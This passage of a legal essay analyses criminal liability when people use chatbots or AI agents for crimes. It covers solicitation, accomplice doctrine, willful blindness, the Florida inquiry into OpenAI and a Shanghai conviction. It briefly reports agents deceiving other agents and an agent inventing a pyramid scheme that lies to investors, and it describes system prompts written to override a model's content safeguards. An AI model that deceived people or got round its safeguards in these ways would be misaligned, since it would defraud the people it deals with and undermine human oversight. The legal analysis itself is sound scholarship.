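The result may be different if the user mistakenly thinks a person is reading. Someone who tries to hire a killer online but reaches a bot could be guilty, because under the Code a solicitation need not reach its intended recipient.

Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime. Under the traditional rule, at least two people must genuinely intend to agree. In a burglary case, the Appellate Court of Illinois (1982) found too little evidence that anyone except the defendant had this intent. Under the Code's looser rule, only the defendant's state of mind matters, so a person can be guilty of conspiring with an undercover officer who pretends to agree. But the other party must still be a person. Gilberto Valle's correspondents could have agreed to a kidnapping, whereas a chatbot can only produce the words of an agreement. Daily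 Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* says that a program has no stake in the user's success and no desire for it.

Cases with undercover officers also provide the best argument for extending conspiracy law to people who plot with chatbots. Another treatise chapter, *§ 29.06 "Plurality" Requirement*, notes that a plotter whose partner turns out to be an officer is no less dangerous than one whose partner is sincere. The same is true when the partner is software, which may also give better advice than a frightened friend would.

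The chapter also gives the opposing argument, that conspiracy is a separate crime because groups are especially dangerous. Their members can divide the work, press each other to continue, and carry on after one of them loses heart. A chatbot can do some of this. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed". Chail later entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He was convicted for what he did and said there, and the chatbot could not have carried out the attack if he had backed out.

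Asking a person to take part in a crime is also riskier than asking a chatbot, because the person may call the police. Someone who asks anyway has shown some commitment to the crime. People type things into a chatbot that they would never say to a friend, and many of them are only venting. Extending solicitation and conspiracy to chatbots that can only talk would expose many of these people to prosecution. Extending them to software that can act is easier to defend but less necessary, because the law of attempt already covers most such cases.

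### When the answer itself is illegal

Some offences, mainly those involving child sexual abuse material, are complete as soon as the material exists or someone possesses it. Asking an image generator for such a picture is therefore closer to committing the offence than to planning it. Utah added artificially generated content to its definition of the material in 2024, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Utah*. British law has covered "pseudo-photographs" of children since the 1990s, and making one is an offence even if the maker shows it to nobody.

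American federal law is narrower for sexual images of children when no real child is shown. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on such images in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), but prosecutors can still use a statute that covers obscene ones. They charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using an image generator to make thousands of obscene images. In 2025 a judge dismissed the possession charge, citing a 1969 precedent that protects private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the production charge proceed, which implies that prompting a model for such an image can be a crime even when possessing it at home is not. The government appealed.

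Canada's ban on child sexual abuse material covers some written works. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception for works that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for personal use. A story written by a chatbot fits that exception badly, because the user did not write it alone and the provider has a copy.

If the model refuses to make an illegal image, the user may still be guilty of an attempt. The Code covers a person who does something with the purpose of causing a forbidden result "without further conduct on his part". A user who submits such a request has done everything he needs to do to commit the crime, while a user who asks for a plan would still have to carry it out.

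The United Kingdom also punishes people for having certain information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a 2019 amendment added viewing it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove the defendant had a terrorist aim. In *R v G* (2009), a mentally ill prisoner said he had collected information about explosives to provoke the guards. The House of Lords held that this was no excuse. It also limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes train timetables, for example.

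A user who gets a detailed answer of this kind from a chatbot and saves it has probably made a record. The Act protects journalists and academic researchers. A novelist would have to offer her book as a reasonable excuse, which prosecutors would then have to disprove.

Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 creates a separate offence, which covers "any conduct in preparation" for terrorism and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A single prompt could count as such conduct, but for this offence the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to commit terrorist acts or help someone else commit them.

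### Agents that act

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act for the user, for example by sending emails or making payments. Criminals have long used other people in a similar way. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse poison and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had never planned for the boy to touch the poison. Under this doctrine, called innocent agency, a person who uses someone without criminal responsibility to carry out a crime commits that crime personally.

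Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest in *The Phantom Agent* that courts could treat a less capable AI as an innocent agent, like a child. The Model Penal Code's wording is an obstacle, because its rule applies to someone who causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to act. But if software is not a person, it is a tool, and someone who uses a tool to commit a crime has committed it themselves. A federal statute also punishes anyone who willfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it directly, and it doesn't require that a person perform the act.

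Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the help of generative AI or "intentionally" prompt the AI to commit it. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) presented this as filling a gap. The drafting is a little odd, since a program has no mental state and so can't strictly commit most offences. A court would probably read "commit" as "carry out the act". Even then, prompting alone is not enough under this provision, because the AI must also do what the user asked.

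Suppose Dana, who earlier had a chatbot write a notice in the style of a bank, now tells an agent to email it to a hundred retired people and collect whatever they pay. *People vs ChatGPT* (Rillotta, 2023) treats this as an easy case, since a person who deliberately sets up an AI to deceive others could face a charge of wire fraud. That offence covers anyone who causes an electronic message to cross a state line to carry out a fraud, even if the victims lose no money. Dana could be guilty as soon as the first email goes out. If the agent refuses, she may still be guilty of an attempt. Under the Code, she would have a defence if she had a change of heart and stopped the agent in time, but not if she stopped it only because she thought the bank had noticed.

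A prosecutor might even argue that a prompt asking an ordinary chatbot to write the notice is itself a message sent to carry out the fraud. Dana would then be guilty of the completed offence before anyone had received anything, but a court might well decide that she was still only preparing to commit it.

Federal policy also relies on existing offences. The White House's 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It cites the statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new crime.

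Agents don't always do what their users intended. If Dana's agent cheats a different retired man from the one she chose, the change of victim doesn't reduce her liability. If it instead breaks into a bank's computers, which is a different kind of crime, prosecutors would need to show that she intended that crime too. In English law, the fact that she foresaw it as possible would only be evidence of intent. Krook suggests that such foresight could be enough for liability, but that was the old rule for people who commit crimes together, which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016).

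In one of Krook's examples, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, "make me lots of money", and is shocked to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The user is not guilty of fraud, because they neither intended the scheme nor knew about it. The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't help the prosecution, because it connects an innocent party's act to a guilty person, and nobody here is guilty. That changes if the user reads the agent's messages, sees that it is lying to investors and leaves it running.

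Recklessness can be enough for some other crimes, such as endangering people's lives. In experiments that Gervais and Nay describe, agents kept pursuing a goal when obstacles blocked them, and deceived each other in negotiations. Gervais and Nay argue that as such findings become widely known, people who release agents into risky settings will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the danger. This argument is more convincing for companies, which can test an agent before releasing it, than for a customer who has used one for a week. Gervais and Nay also raise the possibility of new offences for deploying agents without adequate control, but they would keep criminal law as a last resort.

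Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, likewise expect prosecutors to struggle to find a guilty person when an agent commits the misconduct. Krook tries to measure the problem with five scenarios, each involving four parties, and finds no liability in nine of the twenty combinations of party and scenario. That figure overstates the gap, because five of the nine involve the AI agent, which no existing law could convict. The user's escape from liability in the pyramid-scheme case is better evidence of a gap.

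**An agent that hires a person.** Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can post jobs for people. Suppose Dana's agent hires a courier to collect an envelope of cash from one of her victims. If the courier thinks it is an ordinary delivery, he is innocent and Dana is responsible for what he does. She is probably responsible even if she didn't know the agent would hire anyone, just as the mother in *Michael* was responsible for what the boy did. The Code's rule fits this case better than one where the agent works alone, because the courier is a person. If he suspects a fraud and deliberately avoids asking, he may be guilty as well. But if Dana had asked only for a lawful income and the agent had invented the fraud, neither she nor an unsuspecting courier would have a guilty mind, and the victim would have to rely on a civil claim.

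### The objection that this punishes thought

Many people use a chatbot as a diary, as Jonathan Rinderknecht did. Someone who types out a revenge plan and forgets it by morning has harmed nobody, and punishing them comes close to punishing a thought. Such punishment could also deter people from describing violent urges they want help resisting.

Defenders of such offences reply that the law already punishes some preparation. A burglar is guilty on entering a building with intent to steal, even if he leaves with nothing, and the commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes describes burglary as partly inchoate. Some states also ban the possession of burglars' tools. The treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the Code punishes attempt because a person who purposely takes a substantial step toward a crime is dangerous enough to justify stopping, even if the crime is still some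 way off. The step must strongly corroborate the person's purpose, so that innocent people are less likely to be convicted.

This reply works well for Dana's order to her agent, which starts a fraud and has no innocent explanation, but less well for requests for information, which novelists and worried spouses also make. Section 58 is hard to defend on this basis, because it can convict someone whom nobody suspects of planning an attack. Krook proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards, but concedes that researchers do this for harmless reasons. The offence would also not cover anyone who got a criminal plan from a model without bypassing its safeguards.

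Utah's alternative, *S.B. 131* (2024), applies only after someone commits a crime. It lets a judge treat an AI system's "material assistance" as a reason for a heavier sentence. This avoids punishing thought, but it gives the police no grounds to arrest a user who has typed out a detailed plan for an attack and done nothing else. British police could arrest him for preparing terrorism if they suspected a terrorist aim, but prosecutors could convict him only by proving that he meant to carry out the attack.

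## When a provider's help makes it an accomplice

A person who helps someone else commit a crime can be guilty of that crime too. Lawyers call this aiding and abetting. The helper is an accomplice, the person who carries out the crime is the principal, and under American federal law both face the same maximum sentence. A useful answer from a chatbot is a form of help, so prosecutors who want to hold a provider responsible for a user's crime are likely to start with this charge. They would find it much harder to prove that the company had the required state of mind than to prove that it helped.

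Aiding and abetting requires that someone else commit a crime, that the accomplice do something to help, and that the accomplice intend the help to further the crime. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that an accomplice takes part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and federal judges still quote him.

Dana gave Lee the bank notice, and Lee used it to take a retired man's savings, which makes Lee the principal. Dana is an accomplice if she wanted the man to lose his money, but not if she merely saw a risk that he would. The case is harder if she was practically certain what Lee would do and didn't care. American judges have disagreed about this for more than eighty years, mostly in cases about businesses that sold ordinary goods to criminals. The provider whose chatbot wrote the notice is one step further from the crime than Dana.

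### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a criminal conspiracy case against wholesalers of sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up with illegal distillers. Learned Hand had thrown out their convictions in the appeal court because he thought that a seller who knows of a buyer's crime must also "promote" it and "make it his own" to be guilty. The Supreme Court reached the same result on the narrower ground that the wholesalers did not know the distillers were conspiring together. The justices added that they were deciding nothing else, so the case is weak support for the idea that a supplier's knowledge is never enough to convict.

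Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiracy. The company had sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. A jury could infer that the company wanted Tate's illegal business to succeed.

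The goods mattered too. Anyone might buy sugar, but morphine was a restricted drug, so its seller had more reason to wonder about an enormous order. Most of a chatbot's answers are as ordinary as sugar, but a few, such as detailed instructions for making a weapon, are closer to morphine.

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), California prosecutors charged Louis Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service, with conspiracy to commit prostitution. Lauria admitted that some of his customers were prostitutes and that one of them paid for 500 calls a month. He also kept separate records on known or suspected prostitutes, for his own convenience and that of the police, much as a chatbot provider flags accounts. The California Court of Appeal agreed that he knew what his customers were doing but found too little evidence that he intended to help them.

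The court said a supplier's knowledge can be evidence of intent if the supplier charges criminals inflated prices, sells something with no honest use (such as marked cards), or does an unusually large share of its business with criminals. Lauria had done none of this. In *People v. Roy*, which the California Court of Appeal decided the same day, there was direct evidence that the operator of another answering service had taken part by referring a supposed prostitute to a source of business.

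A general-purpose chatbot with a flat monthly fee looks much like Lauria's service on all these points. But the court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for serious crimes, as when an answering service knows that kidnappers are using it to collect a ransom. On that view, a provider that knew a user was planning a murder and kept answering his questions could be an accomplice. Because Lauria's alleged offence was a misdemeanour, the court did not have to decide the point, and it expressly left open whether knowledge is enough for every felony.

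Other legislatures and courts have been more willing to treat knowledge as enough. Washington State's accomplice statute covers people who help knowing that it will promote or facilitate the crime. New York has a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for people who provide the means or opportunity for a crime while believing they are probably helping someone who intends to commit it. Canada's Criminal Code requires that an accomplice act "for the purpose of aiding" the principal, but in *R v Hibbert* (1995) the Supreme Court of Canada read "purpose" as intention rather than desire. On that reading, a man who lends bank robbers his car for a fee, knowing their plan, can be guilty even if he would rather they failed.

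These looser rules still require someone to know about the crime. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the OpenAI reviewers who read the user's posts in June 2025 did not find a credible and imminent plan. A Canadian prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the company knew more than that and that the company then helped.

When a provider learns of a user's plan also matters. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a man with aiding the use of a gun in a drug deal that ended in gunfire. The Supreme Court held that he was guilty only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away. By the same reasoning, a provider that first learns of a user's plan from the police after an attack did not aid the attack. The Court expressly left open whether a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used, is an accomplice.

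### A nightclub, seven gunmakers and 163,148 notices

More recent Supreme Court decisions have favoured suppliers, but none of the three below was a prosecution.

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) was a civil suit under a U.S. antiterrorism statute. After a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters were recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the statute required conscious and culpable participation in the attack itself. The family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies had given the group special treatment, and the recommendation software treated ISIS videos like any other content.

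The Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a civil case in which a burglar's partner had kept accounts for his trade in stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for a killing he committed during a burglary. Judges using this framework consider the kind of wrong, the amount and duration of the help, and the helper's presence, relationship to the wrongdoer and state of mind. Weaker evidence of knowledge requires stronger evidence of help, and vice versa. Chatbot cases would test this balance, because a conversation can contain a great deal of specific help that no employee knew about. The opinion, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Rieders Travis, describes the civil and criminal rules as roughly similar but not identical.

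In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied criminal accomplice law in a civil suit. A federal statute blocks most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, except those against manufacturers that knowingly break gun laws. Mexico tried to use that exception by alleging that seven American manufacturers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. The Court had "little doubt" that such sales happened and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified the dealers responsible, and the manufacturers sold through independent distributors, so there was little reason to think they knew which dealers were breaking the law.

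The opinion says that accomplice liability usually concerns specific crimes, that merely failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough, and that a merchant isn't liable just because he knows some fraction of his customers will misuse his goods. For the last point it cites the footnote in *Rosemond* that had left the gun-shop owner's case undecided, so the Court had moved some way toward protecting suppliers. The justices strongly doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on normal terms could count as aiding, calling it "far from clear", but they did not rule on the question, so suppliers are not completely protected.

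In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement. Over about two years, Cox had received 163,148 notices on behalf of music companies, each identifying a connection that someone had used for piracy. In that period it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

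Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable in this way only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it are not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright.

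Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have let copyright owners rely on ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability, and wrote that very specific knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Her example is a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it. Cox had no such knowledge, because a notice identified only an internet connection, which a family or a dormitory might share.

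A chatbot provider usually has more information than Cox did, since it stores the user's words and the account they came from. Under Sotomayor's approach, a provider could be liable if its staff had read a definite plan and kept serving the user. The majority's test would protect the same provider in a copyright case unless it had induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Neither opinion decides how a criminal court should handle a chatbot case, but all nine justices required intent, as criminal accomplice law does.

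### Backpage and FedEx

Two federal prosecutions help show what evidence of intent looks like. Backpage was a classified advertising website that carried many ads for prostitution. The Justice Department seized it in 2018 and charged seven people connected with it under the Travel Act, which required proof of intent to promote or facilitate an illegal business. In 2014, federal prosecutors charged FedEx with distributing drugs and conspiring to distribute them because it delivered parcels for online pharmacies that sold without valid prescriptions. Just Security attributes the different outcomes mainly to three facts.

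| | Backpage | FedEx |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed the help was | Staff edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting them past the site's own moderation | FedEx delivered parcels and did not help the pharmacies evade the police |
| Whom it served | Much of the advice was useful only to people selling illegal services | The pharmacies got the same service as other customers |
| The centre of the business | Managers pursued the prostitution market after a competitor, Craigslist, left it | Ordinary deliveries, with the pharmacies a small share |

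Even at Backpage, the company's strategy did not automatically prove the guilt of everyone at the top. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023 a jury convicted two other executives of offences that included conspiring to promote prostitution. It convicted Michael Lacey, a co-founder, of one count of money laundering but could not agree on most of the other charges against him.

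Prosecutors alleged that FedEx received several warnings from regulators and Congress and kept shipping even after pharmacy owners were arrested. They dropped the case four days into the 2016 trial without saying why. The judge had just asked them to call two drug-enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop delivering for the pharmacies.

The three facts are worth looking for, but these two cases can't show how much each one matters. The FedEx trial ended without a verdict when prosecutors dropped the charges, though the judge, Charles Breyer, said in court at the time that the company was factually innocent and had lacked criminal intent. Its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. The agents' silence may have hurt the prosecution more than anything about how FedEx treated its customers.

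This test gives mixed results for an ordinary chatbot. Its help can be more detailed than an edited advertisement, but most of its users are law-abiding and its business does not depend on crime. All three factors would count against WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised on a hacking forum in 2023. According to Just Security, prosecutors will probably concentrate on companies that set up a model to make prohibited content easier to produce, help users get around safeguards, or seek out criminal customers.

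The Justice Department has publicly taken a similar position. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. He was speaking about cryptocurrency software but added that the law treats all technologies alike. His speech does not bind later federal prosecutors or state prosecutors.

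### An answer written for one user

The argument for treating a chatbot's provider as an accomplice is that the provider knowingly helps with a particular crime, because its system writes new material tailored to a user who has already stated a criminal aim. FedEx, by contrast, carries sealed boxes, and Cox carries data that its customers choose.

The defendants in *Taamneh* benefited from mostly transmitting what other people had written. A provider can't say the same, because its model composes the answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), described by Just Security, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The decision supports treating a model's answer as the company's act, but it doesn't help show the company's intent, because the case was a civil claim for careless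 misstatement, which requires none.

An accomplice's help need not be indispensable. A getaway driver is an accomplice even if the robbers could have escaped another way. OpenAI's defence in the Florida case, that its chatbot gave factual answers available elsewhere, therefore does not rule out accomplice liability either. The defence does suggest that the help was slight, which matters more in a civil suit for "substantial assistance" than in a prosecution.

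The next premise, that the provider fits its help to the user, accurately describes the model's answers but is misleading about the company's conduct. Every user gets a custom answer, including one who asks for a birthday poem. John Tate's discounts were special treatment because people at the drug company chose to offer them to him. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI chose to help Phoenix Ikner, the defendant in the Florida State University case. A custom answer also doesn't make the whole service "tailored" to crime under *Cox*, which requires that the service have no substantial lawful use.

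Some users announce a criminal plan, some disguise it as a story, and others ask a series of questions that look sinister only when read together. If the criminal aim becomes clear only in hindsight, the provider has helped with the crime much as a library does when it lends a map to someone who uses it to commit one.

But if the user states the aim plainly and the model helps anyway, the provider can argue that no human at the company shared the aim or even knew of it. A court looks for a guilty mind among the people who act for a company, not in its computers. If nobody has opened the conversation, this argument is probably enough under current law to defeat a charge of aiding and abetting.

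A company's claim that it did not know about a crime is less convincing once a reviewer has read the conversation. If the reviewer recognises a plan to kill someone and the company leaves the account open, each later answer that helps with the plan is a new act of assistance, given with knowledge of the plan. The company would then have to rely on the difference between knowledge and intent, which is a much weaker defence when the crime is murder. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI closed the account its staff had read, and its detection system missed the later account. A company that arranges not to find out about such plans raises the separate problem of deliberate ignorance.

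The reply also fails if the people who designed the system had the guilty mind. An engineer who sets up a model to help with fraud, hoping to attract fraudsters as customers, intends that help even without reading their messages. Training a model to be generally helpful is very different from this, particularly when the company also trains it to refuse. In *Cox*, the majority counted the provider's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it was discouraging infringement.

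Courts distinguish general knowledge that some users commit crimes from specific knowledge of a particular user or crime. Without that distinction, a provider could be liable merely for having many users. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in ten million will use its answers in a violent crime, the provider should expect about 50 such crimes and can be practically certain of at least one. If being certain of a result is as good as intending it, the provider seems to intend those crimes, and so does every large maker of cars or kitchen knives. *Smith & Wesson* treated general knowledge as insufficient even when the gun makers had little real doubt that crimes were occurring.

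A supporter of liability can still object that this rewards companies for automating. If a company employed a thousand people to answer the same questions, and one of them knowingly helped plan a murder to please a paying customer, prosecutors could charge the employee and perhaps the company. When software gives the same advice, the victim is no better off, but there may be nobody to convict. That gap is a good reason to consider a new offence or a civil remedy, but a court can't fill it by pretending that someone at the company had the necessary intent.

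### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In spring 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chats, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether existing law already covers OpenAI's conduct. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as responsible as the perpetrator if the crime is committed or attempted. Uthmeier added that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

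His statement describes the act of helping but omits the required state of mind. Florida's standard jury instruction on accomplices requires that the defendant had a conscious intent that someone commit the crime. Even a person who had answered Ikner's questions would not be guilty of murder for that alone. Prosecutors would have to show that the person wanted the shooting to happen, or at least persuade a jury to infer it from what the person had been told. Because ChatGPT is not a person, they would need to find that intent among OpenAI's staff.

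The subpoena covers OpenAI's policies and training materials from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also covers organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT. These documents could show who made decisions and what risks they had considered, but are much less likely to show that anyone wanted a student to shoot people. They would therefore be more useful for proving recklessness or negligence than aiding and abetting.

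Florida prosecutors could instead accuse the company of its own crime, manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires a reckless disregard for human life but no wish to help a killer. Just Security cites a discouraging precedent from Arizona, where prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a show on her phone.

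In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed new offences. Espy (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* that they would punish corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes". *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (WFSU News, 2026) describes penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. Much will depend on the wording of any bill. A law that punished a company whenever its chatbot helped a criminal would remove the mental-state requirement that protected Lauria, while one modelled on New York's facilitation offence would still require someone to believe that they were probably helping with a crime.

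A new Florida offence could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The proposal may be a sign that Uthmeier doubts how far the current law extends, although a prosecutor can reasonably want a clearer statute even if he thinks the current one is sufficient. The Florida legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

Uthmeier also brought a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, arguing that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. An injunction would restrict what OpenAI may do without deciding whether it is guilty of anything. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, at that point still described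 the criminal side as a probe into possible charges.

### The Shanghai prosecution

Chinese prosecutors have won convictions over a chatbot's output under a different theory. The companion app Alien Chat let users talk to invented characters. Its developers were integrators who built it on another company's language model. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two of them, surnamed Liu and Chen, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced Liu to four years in prison and Chen to eighteen months.

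The court treated the developers as principals, so it did not need to decide whether they had helped their users commit a crime. Its main evidence of intent was the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before users interact with it. According to Chinese press accounts of the judgment, Liu and Chen had written instructions that overrode the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. Examiners also reviewed about 12,500 passages of conversation from 150 paying users and classed roughly 3,600 passages (29%) as obscene. The app had more than 100,000 registered users, most of whom paid nothing, so the sample is weak evidence of how the typical user behaved.

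Both men appealed. The defence argues that the men wanted to make the characters livelier and more human, and that users steered their own private conversations. A higher court in Shanghai heard the appeal in January 2026 and adjourned without a decision. One disputed point was whether the developers' instructions had caused the obscene output.

An American prosecutor could rarely bring the same case, because written sexual fantasy between an adult and a chatbot is usually legal in the United States. But a system prompt would be useful evidence in other prosecutions. It contains the developers' own words and applies to every conversation, so prosecutors can use it to prove what the developers wanted without showing that they read any user's messages. The defence's point about causation would still matter, because if the model would have written the same passages without the instructions,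 the prompt is good evidence of what Liu and Chen hoped for but much weaker evidence that they caused it.

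## Willful blindness and what a company knows

If a company is guilty only when it knows about a crime, it has a reason not to read its prompt logs. Courts counter that tactic mainly with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats defendants as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Courts developed the doctrine in cases against individuals, such as drug couriers and receivers of stolen goods. It is harder to apply to a company with thousands of employees and software that processes more text than all of them combined.

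### The two-part test

The modern American definition of willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply a similar one to the American brand Sunbeam. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to Sunbeam.

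SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement. The Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gives two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices thought a jury could easily find both. Pentalpha had researched the market and considered SEB's design worth copying. The justices could see no reason for it to keep the lawyer uninformed except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

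The lower court had used a looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected it because a known risk need not be highly probable, and a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

Dana's courier, who collects an envelope of cash from one of her fraud victims, shows how willful blindness differs from similar mental states. If he is fairly sure the money comes from a fraud and walks off when the victim starts to explain the payment, he is willfully blind. If he sees a substantial risk of fraud and takes the job anyway, without avoiding any answer, he is reckless. If fraud never crosses his mind but would have occurred to a reasonable courier, he is negligent. A civil court might also find that he had constructive knowledge, which means the law treats him as knowing whatever a reasonable person in his place would have found out, even without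 proof of what he actually believed.

The second requirement is hard to apply to someone who just doesn't ask. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who had rented a house to gamblers, because the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on willful blindness. The landlord had shown little curiosity about his tenants, but he had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. The Canadian test is easier to meet. Under *Sansregret v The Queen* (1985), a person is willfully blind if he sees the need to inquire but chooses not to because he doesn't want to know the answer.

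Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, objected that willful blindness "is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge. He suggested that blame may depend on a person's reasons for staying blind, and gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand. Kennedy added that the Court appeared to be approving the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a civil case, without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. The majority didn't address whether good reasons for staying blind make a difference, which matters a great deal to a company that leaves chats unread to protect its users' privacy.

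### What an online service has to know

Aimster was a free service, launched around 2000, that let people swap files, mostly copyrighted songs, through instant-messaging programs. Its software encrypted the transfers, and its owner, John Deep, argued that he therefore couldn't know what anyone was copying. The trial judge found that Aimster had at least constructive knowledge, according to Internet Law Treatise's *In Re Aimster Copyright Litig*. On appeal, Posner (2003) wrote in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* that Deep had used encryption to avoid learning "what surely he strongly suspects to be the case", and that this amounted to knowledge.

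Deep had plenty of reason to suspect infringement. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples of file sharing, and for $4.95 a month members could download the forty most popular songs with a single click. Posner added that encryption is not suspect in itself, because it fosters privacy, which he called "a social benefit". AOL was then testing an encrypted version of its messaging service, and he did not think that would make AOL liable. But Deep offered no evidence that hiding the transfers from Aimster itself, as well as from outsiders, added important value to the service or saved much money. He also produced no evidence that anyone had used Aimster lawfully.

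That reasoning requires the operator to justify its design, which the later *Global-Tech* test does not. That requirement made sense at an early stage of a civil case, when a judge only had to estimate who would probably win. In a prosecution, the state would have to prove that the operator chose encryption to stay ignorant.

Posner did not require proof that Deep knew of any particular song or user because, as far as the evidence showed, the whole service was for piracy. eBay was different because its sellers offered both real and fake goods. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeit silver jewellery. It had bought "Tiffany" pieces on the site in two test programmes and reported that about three-quarters were fake. The trial judge found flaws in those tests but accepted that a significant portion of the listed pieces were counterfeit and that eBay knew some might be fake.

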